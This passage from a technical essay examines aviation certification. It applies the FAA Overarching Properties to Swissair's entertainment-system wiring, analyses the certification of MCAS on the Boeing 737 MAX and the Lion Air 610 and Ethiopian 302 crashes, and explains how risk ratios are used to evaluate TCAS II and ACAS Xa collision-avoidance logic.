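The Overarching Properties, which came out of the FAA initiative described earlier, apply a similar idea to any product that needs approval for use on an aircraft. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum that is not official guidance, explains the definitions behind them.

| Property | What must be true | Informal version |
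|---|---|---|
| Intent | The "defined intended behavior" captures the "desired behavior" accurately and leaves nothing out | The product is specified properly |
| Correctness | The product as built is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions | It does the right things |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the defined intended behavior does not require has no unacceptable impact | It does no wrong things |

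*Desired behavior* means the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including what they want the product not to do and constraints from regulations and the safety assessment. *Defined intended behavior* is the record of these needs and constraints, typically a set of requirements. *Foreseeable operating conditions* include all known normal and abnormal conditions. An *unacceptable impact* is one that "compromises the safety assessment".

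Holloway gives two reasons for allowing parts that nobody required. Developers often reuse an existing item and need only some of what it does. They also make design decisions that create new requirements, called derived requirements, rather than following from the original ones. Developers are supposed to record derived requirements and pass them to safety specialists, and innocuity provides additional assurance that they do no harm.

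The FAA's paragraph 25.1309(a)(2) applies to whole items of equipment that safety does not depend on, while innocuity applies to the unrequired parts of any product, including a flight control computer. The paragraph covers the film player in an entertainment system, but innocuity does not, because the system's specification requires the player.

### Applying the properties to Swissair's system

**Intent.** Swissair needed the entertainment system to lose power when pilots used the CABIN BUS switch. The aircraft's approved design and the smoke checklist both relied on that. A complete record of the desired behaviour would have included this constraint, but the design documents specified a connection that violated it, so the system lacked intent regardless of how well it played films.

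Correctness is harder to judge. After the accident, the FAA tested the system in a laboratory with short circuits, excess current and cooling fan failures, and the components behaved as designed every time. The installation was less satisfactory. On some of Swissair's other aircraft, the wiring did not match the drawings, and where the drawings gave no route, inspectors had nothing to check it against.

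**Innocuity.** Installers had fitted cabling and rack supports for the economy cabin, although Swissair never equipped those seats with the entertainment system on the accident aircraft. The spare cabling may well be harmless, but someone has to show that it is. The connection to AC Bus 2 is more serious. It resembles a derived requirement, because the designers chose that bus to get enough power, and showing films to passengers did not require that particular bus. Its impact was unacceptable because it defeated a step in the smoke procedure. The connection can count against both intent and innocuity, but this overlap is not a problem because a product needs both for approval.

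Innocuity does not cover the heat from the 257-seat version, because the heat came from components that the specification required, and innocuity covers only parts that it does not require. Under the definitions, the heat would count against the system only if the stakeholders' needs and constraints included a limit on it. Protection against side effects of required parts therefore depends on somebody having thought of them. Holloway's informal summary, that the product "does not cause harm", is broader than the definition of innocuity.

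The properties also assume that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. Applicants must state this assumption but need not justify it. Holloway defends the assumption on the grounds that aviation has long inferred competence from compliance with its rules. The companies on the Swissair project had the credentials the FAA required but lacked the relevant knowledge of the MD-11.

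Holloway considers whether a product needs innocuity if its functions cannot affect safety. Some might say it does not, and others might say that such a product is trivially innocuous. Swissair's entertainment system had a dangerous power connection, even though its films were harmless and an entertainment system seems an obvious example of such a product.

Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval. Since 2016 their supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and is still unfit to fly, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because desired behaviour includes every constraint the stakeholders express, so a defender can answer many proposed counterexamples by saying that a constraint was missing from the record. The Swissair connection would fail as a counterexample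 for that reason. The properties may be sufficient in principle but still give an assessor little help in finding the missing constraint.

### When nobody can list the unrequired behaviour

An applicant can test a required function against its requirement, but showing that the product is harmless means making a claim about everything else it contains. An engineer can trace each cable in the wiring. However, the applicant may not have the design of bought-in electronics or software, in which case it cannot list what the unneeded parts might do.

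Holloway answers that the safety assessment must address the whole product, but can do so by "identifying limits" on parts that the applicant cannot analyse directly. It must not treat the parts that are not required in isolation, because that would miss their interactions with the rest of the product.

One practical approach is to limit what an unexamined part can affect, as the CABIN BUS switch did. It protected against electrical faults in cabin equipment, even those no designer had imagined, provided that the equipment took its power through the switch. Circuit breakers are also a general safeguard, but they miss some arcs. With either safeguard, the applicant doesn't have to list everything the equipment might do, which is impossible, and can instead list a smaller number of assumptions about the safeguard. Those assumptions still need checking. For the switch, someone who knew the aircraft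 could have checked them by looking at the wiring diagram.

Testing alone is less convincing because the FAA's laboratory tests covered only faults the testers had thought of and could not reproduce an unknown cable route behind the cockpit panel.

Methods for evaluating the properties have developed slowly. European case studies completed in 2018 found deficiencies both in judging the product directly and in judging the process that produced it. The group behind the properties then turned to explicit arguments, in which an applicant sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a product has each property. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on this approach. A later paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, lists five misconceptions about the properties, including the complaint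 that they are too abstract to be practical.

For the entertainment system, such an argument could have included a claim that a reviewer can check, such as "turning off the CABIN BUS switch removes all power from this system". A comparable claim is much harder to find when the required and unrequired behaviour come from the same parts, as with the unrequested abilities of an AI model, because no switch can disconnect one without the other.

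## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false signal from one sensor led the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation in its failure analysis, but classed it as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly bring the aircraft under control.

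*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest account of the certification. It is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing assumed about pilots. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the final report on Lion Air 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

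### What MCAS was for

The MAX is a derivative of the 737 Next Generation (NG), with larger engines in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. The rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall, and the new engines could have had that effect.

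MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the column. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, to relieve a steady force on the column, whereas MCAS used it to change how the column felt. JATR considered this a new use of a control surface, one the regulations had not accounted for. KNKT adds that MCAS also had a commercial purpose, which was to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

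As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second to bring the nose down, and moved it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again after five seconds.

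### How MCAS grew

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres such as wind-up turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. At high speed it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Flight tests then showed unacceptable stall characteristics at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds and to flight without hard turns. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian finding that this expansion raised the limit to 2.5°.

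The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27° per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.6° in just over two seconds and stops, probably before the pilot has reacted. Moving it 2.5° takes more than nine seconds, and the aircraft gets further out of trim throughout.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. Boeing had added MCAS to the existing single-channel speed trim system and did not have it compare the sensors. The certification process made this easier to miss. For a derivative aircraft, the applicant reassesses what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors were unchanged from the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both categories, even though they could affect MCAS. Members of JATR later recommended that assessments also cover "areas affecting a change".

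### The failure conditions and their classes

Boeing assigned different classes to different MCAS failure conditions.

| Failure condition | Class | What followed from the class |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of MCAS | Minor | A target of 10⁻³, with no numerical analysis required |
| Unwanted activation in the normal flight envelope, up to full authority | Major | No fault tree required |
| An MCAS failure in a part of the envelope that the aircraft seldom enters | Hazardous | A target of 10⁻⁷ |

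For the hazardous condition, Boeing counted the 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope toward the target of 10⁻⁷. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁴, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. JATR objected that the FAA had meant the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for meeting the targets in 25.1309.

The "major" classification mattered most in the accidents. It meant that Boeing did not have to trace the effects of each possible component failure. KNKT believes that doing so would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. The rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply either. A single sensor was therefore acceptable as long as the classification was correct.

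Boeing also had an aircraft-level analysis of single and multiple failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it covered only what engineers considered the worst case, in which one sensor gives no reading and the other gives a false one. That combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a single false reading much more dangerous, and the analysis did not cover that case separately.

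### The pilots that Boeing assumed

The major class rested on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing used for the flight controls of all its models:

- They readily recognise an unwanted control input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They can do this without exceptional skill or strength.
- They immediately trim away any increased force on the column.
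- They follow the procedures they have memorised.

The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots move two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then trim with a hand wheel. According to the NTSB, all four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

The assumption that pilots would need one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react also came from guidance. In those four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1°, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty.

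JATR could not find any study that supported these times. The FAA had written them for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The three-second figure appeared in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Applicants had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the abnormal event.

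### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at a rate and for a duration consistent with MCAS, and the pilots could feel the column force increase, see the trim wheel turn and notice the nose dropping. The tests did not include the false sensor reading that would cause this movement in service, or the other warnings that reading would set off.

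| | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of each MCAS movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Number of activations | One | Several on one flight, more than 20 on the other |
| Moving trim wheel and heavier column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed | No | Yes |

The sources differ on what Boeing did after it extended MCAS to low speeds. The NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and kept their original classifications. The KNKT says the tests never included the full 2.5° of stabilizer movement. The JATR found no documented safety analysis after Revision C of the software requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, and the certified aircraft used Revision E. If all three are right, the re-evaluation did not cover the full low-speed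 movement and was not recorded in the safety assessment.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and decided it was no worse than a single activation, because pilots would return the aircraft to trim each time. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5° and the pilot corrects only 1° each time, two activations leave the stabiliser 3° out of trim, more than one activation could cause. Using the trim switches also reset MCAS, so a pilot who corrected too little made the next activation possible.

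### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that was misaligned by about 21°. The required installation test should have detected the misalignment, but KNKT could not establish whether the mechanic had done the test successfully.

Another crew then flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. The captain saw the stabiliser trimming the nose down by itself and, after the third time, used the cutout switches. He trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight, while the stick shaker stayed active. In the maintenance log he reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but not the stick shaker or the stabiliser problem. He did tell the airline in a separate safety report that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, but the safety department did not process the report until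 office hours the next morning. The next crew did not discuss the aircraft's earlier faults before departure.

On flight 610 the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, about the time it needs to move the stabilizer 2.5°. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed, but did not use electric trim until MCAS had finished. At the second activation he used electric trim after eight seconds. KNKT points out that pilots were reacting to the heavy column, not to MCAS, so it was natural to pull first and trim later.

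The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, and the automatic trimming stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. At the next activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As MCAS kept activating, the force on the column reached 103 pounds (about 46 kg), and the aircraft continued to descend.

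KNKT also found weaknesses in the crew's coordination, the first officer's training and the airline's maintenance. But the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so it is hard to blame them for not diagnosing it. A crew had recovered from the fault the day before, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit and knew about the new sensor.

### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told MAX crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused the aircraft to trim nose-down. The Ethiopian crew's actions are therefore a better test than the Lion Air crew's of whether the procedure was enough. The NTSB reconstructed the Ethiopian flight from the preliminary accident report.

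Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° higher than the right sensor's. The stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides diverged. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after MCAS stopped, the captain began to trim the nose back up, but he only partly reversed the movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

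The crew then used the cutout switches, the step that Boeing and the FAA relied on. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the crew found that trimming by hand was not working. The hand wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft began its final dive.

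The order of the steps was crucial because a pilot who cut out the electric trim before using it to restore balance had to rely on a manual trim wheel that might be too heavy to turn. JATR recommended that the procedure stress this order. It also noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel, so pilots could not have learned from it how heavy the wheel might become.

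### The failure and the function

With the FAA's definitions, it is possible to say which parts of this sequence were failures.

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The left sensor gave a false angle of attack | A failure, specifically a malfunction. On the Lion Air aircraft, the misaligned replacement points to an earlier human error. |
| The display did not show that the two angles of attack disagreed (Lion Air) | An implementation error. The certified design included this message, but the software omitted it on aircraft without an optional indicator. |
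| MCAS trimmed the nose down | The function working on a false input |
| MCAS trimmed again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it | The function working as specified |

Repeating the command makes some sense when the angle-of-attack reading is true, because an angle that stays high may need more correction. A false reading stays high whatever the aircraft does, so the condition that triggers the command persists. The hazard required both a bad signal and a function with too much authority over the stabiliser to rely on an unchecked signal.

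Boeing called the condition "uncommanded MCAS function", while the NTSB called it "unintended MCAS operation". The NTSB's term is more accurate, since the computer did command the movement. It also suggests what went wrong in Boeing's analysis, which treated the condition like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested the pilots' response regardless of the cause, but it expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its *continuous* movement. MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later, so they could easily think they had solved the problem. An analyst needs to know how the function behaves to predict how pilots will interpret its malfunction.

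### How much the FAA knew about the function

The FAA did not have a full statement of what MCAS was for. JATR found that the description was scattered over several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG versions. Boeing's submissions did not clearly show MCAS's intended function, its architecture or its connections to other systems. Boeing did not update its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to show that MCAS now worked at low speeds and helped the aircraft meet the stall requirements.

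Some FAA staff had received briefings, but the information reached "disconnected groups", which JATR thought made the implications hard to recognise. It believed that if FAA specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the applicant settle how to show compliance. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots move with the control column.

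The staff responsible for training requirements also knew too little about MCAS. Around the time it was extended to low speeds, MCAS was removed from the draft crew operating manual, and no formal process ensured that all the specialists agreed.

The FAA had also passed much of the work to Boeing. It at first kept responsibility for approving safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated this to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. These employees belonged to an organisation of about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of 45. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not consider delegation unsafe in itself.

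A fuller statement of function could also have made MCAS subject to a stricter standard for failures. JATR could not rule out that MCAS and related functions acted as a stall identification system, in which the nose-down movement they produced signalled to pilots that the aircraft had stalled. FAA guidance does not accept such a system if a single failure can trigger it. If the FAA had described MCAS that way, its reliance on a single sensor would have been a problem under that guidance, even if MCAS failures were still classified as major.

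JATR also found no integrated safety assessment of the complete MCAS function as part of the whole aircraft, and parts of the NG's assessment had been reused in the MAX's without enough scrutiny. A false angle-of-attack reading, which produced confusing warnings on the NG, could also make MCAS move the stabiliser on the MAX, but Boeing kept its earlier assumptions about how crews would respond.

### Did 25.1302 apply?

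The rule on cockpit use, 25.1302, was formally part of the MAX's certification. JATR checked the type certificate data sheet, the official record of the rules an aircraft must meet. The sheet lists exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for 25.1302, which indicates that the rule applied to the entire aircraft. The rule took effect in July 2013, about a year after Boeing applied to certify the MAX, so Boeing presumably chose to comply with it.

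Boeing and the FAA applied 25.1302 only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, and nobody assessed it. Nobody marked MCAS for extra human factors scrutiny either, so no test examined whether its design suited the crew. Full compliance may have been impossible anyway, because 25.1302 depends on the latest rule on crew alerts, which the MAX's warning system did not fully meet.

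Boeing would have a weak argument that MCAS falls outside 25.1302, which covers equipment for the crew's use. MCAS had no switch or display of its own, but it changed the feel of the column and responded to the trim switches, both of which pilots use constantly. The rule also requires that equipment behave predictably, and pilots could not predict the behaviour of a function that their manual did not mention.

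Boeing also did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had it. JATR disagreed, citing important differences between the two versions. The 787's autothrottle had likewise seemed familiar because of an earlier use of the same idea.

### What changed afterwards

The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. Later that year, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override its maximum movement with the column. The first change prevents a single failed sensor from activating MCAS. The other two limit what MCAS can do if the signal is still wrong, so the aircraft no longer depends on pilots acting within a few seconds. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team of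 safety, systems and flight test experts that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign.

To implement section 115 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA put more emphasis in AC 25.1309-1B on clearly documenting certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The circular also refers to a separate policy on giving the FAA an outline of new and changed systems at the start of a project to amend a type certificate. That policy addresses JATR's complaint about scattered descriptions.

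Documenting an assumption, such as a pilot response time of four seconds, makes it easier to challenge, but the assumption may still be wrong. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The manufacturers' group GAMA has since published a method for predicting crew errors (2024) and a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests (2025). Both are useful for testing such assumptions, but as industry publications they are not binding.

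AC 25.1309-1B still lets applicants take credit for crew action, but it lists crew procedures as only one of eleven principles of fail-safe design, alongside redundancy and limits on a failure's effects, and says that one principle alone is "seldom adequate". The original MCAS relied mainly on pilots to deal with unwanted activation. JATR found that this went against Boeing's instructions, which called for engineers to remove a hazard or protect against it by design before relying on pilots.

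### Poor execution or a poor division?

One explanation is that the methods for assessing function and failure were sound, but Boeing and the FAA applied them badly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, said the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

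Much of the evidence supports him. Rule 25.1309 already required the analysis to consider what warnings the crew would get and what they would have to do. ARP4754A, which Boeing had chosen to follow, explained how to assess modifications. Without any new rule, Boeing could have simulated a false angle of attack together with the warnings it causes. If pilots had struggled, Boeing would have had to classify the failure as more severe, and a catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

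This explanation understates two defects in the rules. First, the four-second response came from FAA guidance that had no research behind it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's conclusion that the assumptions about crew response were "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major". Second, JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on derivative aircraft, but the rule still failed to bring the sensors into the assessment. Neither defect comes from separating function from failure.

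The other explanation is that the separation itself created a gap. The best evidence is the treatment of pilots. The failure analysis relied on pilots to respond in a certain way. Whether they could is the kind of human factors question that 25.1302 raises, but nobody assessed MCAS under that rule. Specialists on each side could have assumed that the other had dealt with the question. The dangerous case also involved both sides, because a working function acted on a failed signal. An engineer who checked MCAS only with correct readings might have found little wrong. JATR had no concerns about the normal operation of the high-speed version.

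However, this explanation does not fit how Boeing organised the work. JATR found that each system team did both the design and the related safety assessment, so the same people handled function and failure. The gaps JATR described were between systems, between changed and unchanged equipment, and between the FAA's certification and training staff. Merging the assessments of function and failure would not have closed any of these gaps. A thorough analysis under 25.1309(b) could also have revealed the hazard by itself, because a failure condition includes all the consequences of a false signal.

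Poor execution, to which poor guidance contributed, therefore explains more of what happened than the division between the assessments does. The division did harm at one point, where the failure analysis relied on an assumption about pilots and nobody tested whether pilots would behave that way. That gap can be closed without merging the assessments. The failure analysis would have to list every human response it relies on, and human factors specialists would have to test each one under realistic conditions and retest it whenever the function gains authority. In 2016, this would have meant repeating the MCAS simulator tests with 2.5° of movement, repeated activations and the stick shaker running.

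## Collision avoidance: measuring the harm a working system does

In the cases so far, assessors could quantify failures but relied on judgement to decide whether working equipment might do harm. Airborne collision avoidance is an exception, because engineers estimate how many near-collisions a fault-free system would fail to prevent and how many it would cause.

### What TCAS II and ACAS X do

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) is a last resort for when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. According to Suchy's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024), about 30,000 aircraft carry a system of this type.

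TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies where each aircraft is and how fast it is closing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) describes two kinds of message that pilots may get if another aircraft seems likely to come too close. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and shows where the other aircraft is. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS II never advises a turn, and it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

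The successor to TCAS II is ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives largely the same advice but chooses it by a different method. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022).

### When the equipment fails

Applicants analyse failures of TCAS II much as they would failures of wheel brakes, with a functional hazard assessment and a probability calculation. The limits below come from the FAA's guidance, and the severity classes come from *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023).

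| Failure condition | What happens | Class | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The system cannot do its job | Not given | 10⁻³ |
| Missing advisory | A threat is present, but the advisory is late or absent and the crew has no sign of a fault | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ near airports, 10⁻⁵ en route |
| Incorrect advisory | A threat is present, and a failure leads to advice that reduces separation | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ near airports, 10⁻⁵ en route |
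| False advisory | A malfunction or a false track produces an advisory | Major | 10⁻⁴ near airports, 10⁻⁵ en route |

The limit for incorrect advisories covers hardware only. Developers work to assurance level B on software that could produce an incorrect or missing advisory.

A hazardous condition normally has a target of 10⁻⁷, so these limits are 100 to 1,000 times looser. Maggard explains that the FAA gave credit for air traffic control and for pilots looking out of the window. The guidance also lets applicants assume that a potential threat appears once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. An advisory is missing only if a threat appears while a hidden fault is present. On those assumptions, the limits can be met with a hidden-fault probability of up to 1 in 1,000 near airports (10⁻³ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁴) or 1 in 500 en route (2 × 10⁻³ × 1/200 = 10⁻⁵).

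A collision over Brazil in 2006 led the FAA to pay more attention to hidden faults. The pilots of an Embraer business jet had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, so neither they nor the crew of an oncoming Boeing 737 received a warning. Everyone on the 737 died. The FAA later added the missing advisory to its list of failure conditions, but Maggard reports that some applicants and FAA offices still classed an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or as having no safety effect.

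The definitions in the table don't cover errors in the advice logic itself. An advisory counts as missing if it comes later than the logic "indicates is necessary", and as incorrect only if a failure caused the bad advice. If the logic calls for a climb when the pilots should descend, the failure analysis doesn't record the error.

The industry standard specifies this logic in detail, including a version in pseudocode, and the FAA requires every manufacturer to implement it exactly, because two aircraft can coordinate only if their computers follow the same rules. The standards committees and aviation authorities therefore judge the logic when they adopt or revise the standard, while each applicant analyses the failures of its own installation.

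### The risk ratio

Engineers judge the logic by simulating encounters, which are pairs of flight paths covering roughly the last minute before two aircraft pass. They run each encounter first with both aircraft flying their original paths, then with the collision avoidance system giving advice and simulated pilots following it. No equipment fails in these runs, although engineers may add the sensor errors that the standards permit.

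They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field. Counting near-collisions lets engineers treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its exact shape. The main measure is the risk ratio:

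risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability of a near-collision without it.

A ratio of 100% means the system makes no difference overall, and a higher ratio means it does more harm than good. Near-collisions that occur with the system in use are either *unresolved*, meaning they would also have happened without it, or *induced*, meaning they would not have.

Suppose that engineers simulate a million encounters, and 1,000 of them are near-collisions when neither aircraft has a system. They then test two designs.

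| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved near-collisions | 40 | 10 |
| Induced near-collisions | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |
| Unresolved part of the risk ratio | 4% | 1% |
| Induced part of the risk ratio | 1% | 4% |
| Risk ratio | 5% | 5% |

Both designs remove 95% of the risk overall, but design B endangers four times as many flights that would otherwise have passed safely. Some induced cases are unavoidable because a system has to give advice before anyone knows exactly what the other aircraft will do. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) treats an excessive number of them as a sign that the logic may be creating a hazard in particular conditions.

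EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) sets out the European criteria for ACAS Xa. The system should have a risk ratio at least 5% lower than that of TCAS II, with no increase in either the unresolved or the induced part, so designers cannot reduce one part by increasing the other. These criteria compare the new system with the old one, whereas the targets for equipment failure are absolute probabilities.

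### Published figures

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in millions of simulated encounters based on European radar data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested version 7.1 for American traffic in 2009 with 500,000 simulated encounters.

| Encounters | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, all encounters, pilots follow the advice | About 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
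| Europe, both aircraft equipped, pilots follow the advice | Below 0.2% | Below 0.2% |
| United States, both aircraft equipped, both crews respond | 1.59% | Not tested |
| United States, both aircraft equipped, one crew does not respond | 9.61% | Not tested |
| United States, other aircraft unequipped | 12.29% | Not tested |

Most of the remaining European risk involves aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. Traffic simulated without any such system had 3,835 near-collisions, about 2,280 of them between aircraft that would normally be equipped. With TCAS II, about 188 remained, only about 4 of them between equipped aircraft. By subtraction, roughly 184 of the 1,555 near-collisions that involved unequipped aircraft remained, or 12%, which is close to the American figure.

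The two studies agree much less on encounters between equipped aircraft, where the American ratio is about eight times the European one. The equipment is the same, but the studies used different traffic and simulators. A risk ratio therefore describes a system in particular traffic and under particular assumptions.

These figures also allow a rough comparison between the risk from failure and the risk that remains when the system works. If TCAS II were out of action in one encounter in 1,000, the European ratio of 4.9% would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. A purchaser who looked only at the failure analysis would therefore miss almost all the remaining risk. But when both aircraft are equipped, the logic leaves so little risk that EUROCONTROL considers even electronic failures more important.

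ACAS Xa's advantage also varies with the traffic. ICAO reports about 20% fewer near-collisions than with TCAS II, while *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports reductions of 17% to 54% across different sets of encounters. EUROCONTROL, which charts unresolved and induced risk separately, found that ACAS Xa reduced induced risk by about 19% when the other aircraft broadcast its own position, but made no significant difference otherwise.

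### Logic produced by optimisation

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, including the thresholds for time and distance. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes how they used optimisation to produce the logic of ACAS Xa.

The developers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. They then assigned a penalty to each undesirable event, large for a near-collision and much smaller for an alert or a reversal of earlier advice. A computer used dynamic programming to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every modelled situation, and stored the results in large tables. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, allows for uncertainty in those estimates, and looks up the advice in the tables.

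Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. An alert is then worth giving if it reduces the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 1,000. If the developers doubled the penalty for an alert, the system would not give one until it reduced that probability by more than 2 in 1,000.

Dynamic programming finds the best policy only if the model and the penalties are right. Nobody knew the right penalties in advance, so the developers ran each version in simulated encounters, judged its behaviour and adjusted them. At first they penalised only near-collisions and a few kinds of advice, but they needed many more penalties to get acceptable behaviour. Human judgement about the intended function therefore still matters, but the developers express it through penalties instead of thresholds. A badly chosen penalty would be a mistake in the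 requirements, much like a badly chosen threshold in the Warsaw braking logic, but harder to spot by reading the design.

Simulation can expose such mistakes. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa did significantly worse than TCAS II between about 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. The two systems left almost the same unresolved risk, but ACAS Xa induced more near-collisions. Engineers traced many of these to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or both descend. ACAS Xa sometimes advised a crew to level off in a way that took their aircraft through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL still recommended approval because this disadvantage was about a tenth of the overall benefit, but asked for work to reduce the disadvantage.

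### Unnecessary alerts and pilots' trust

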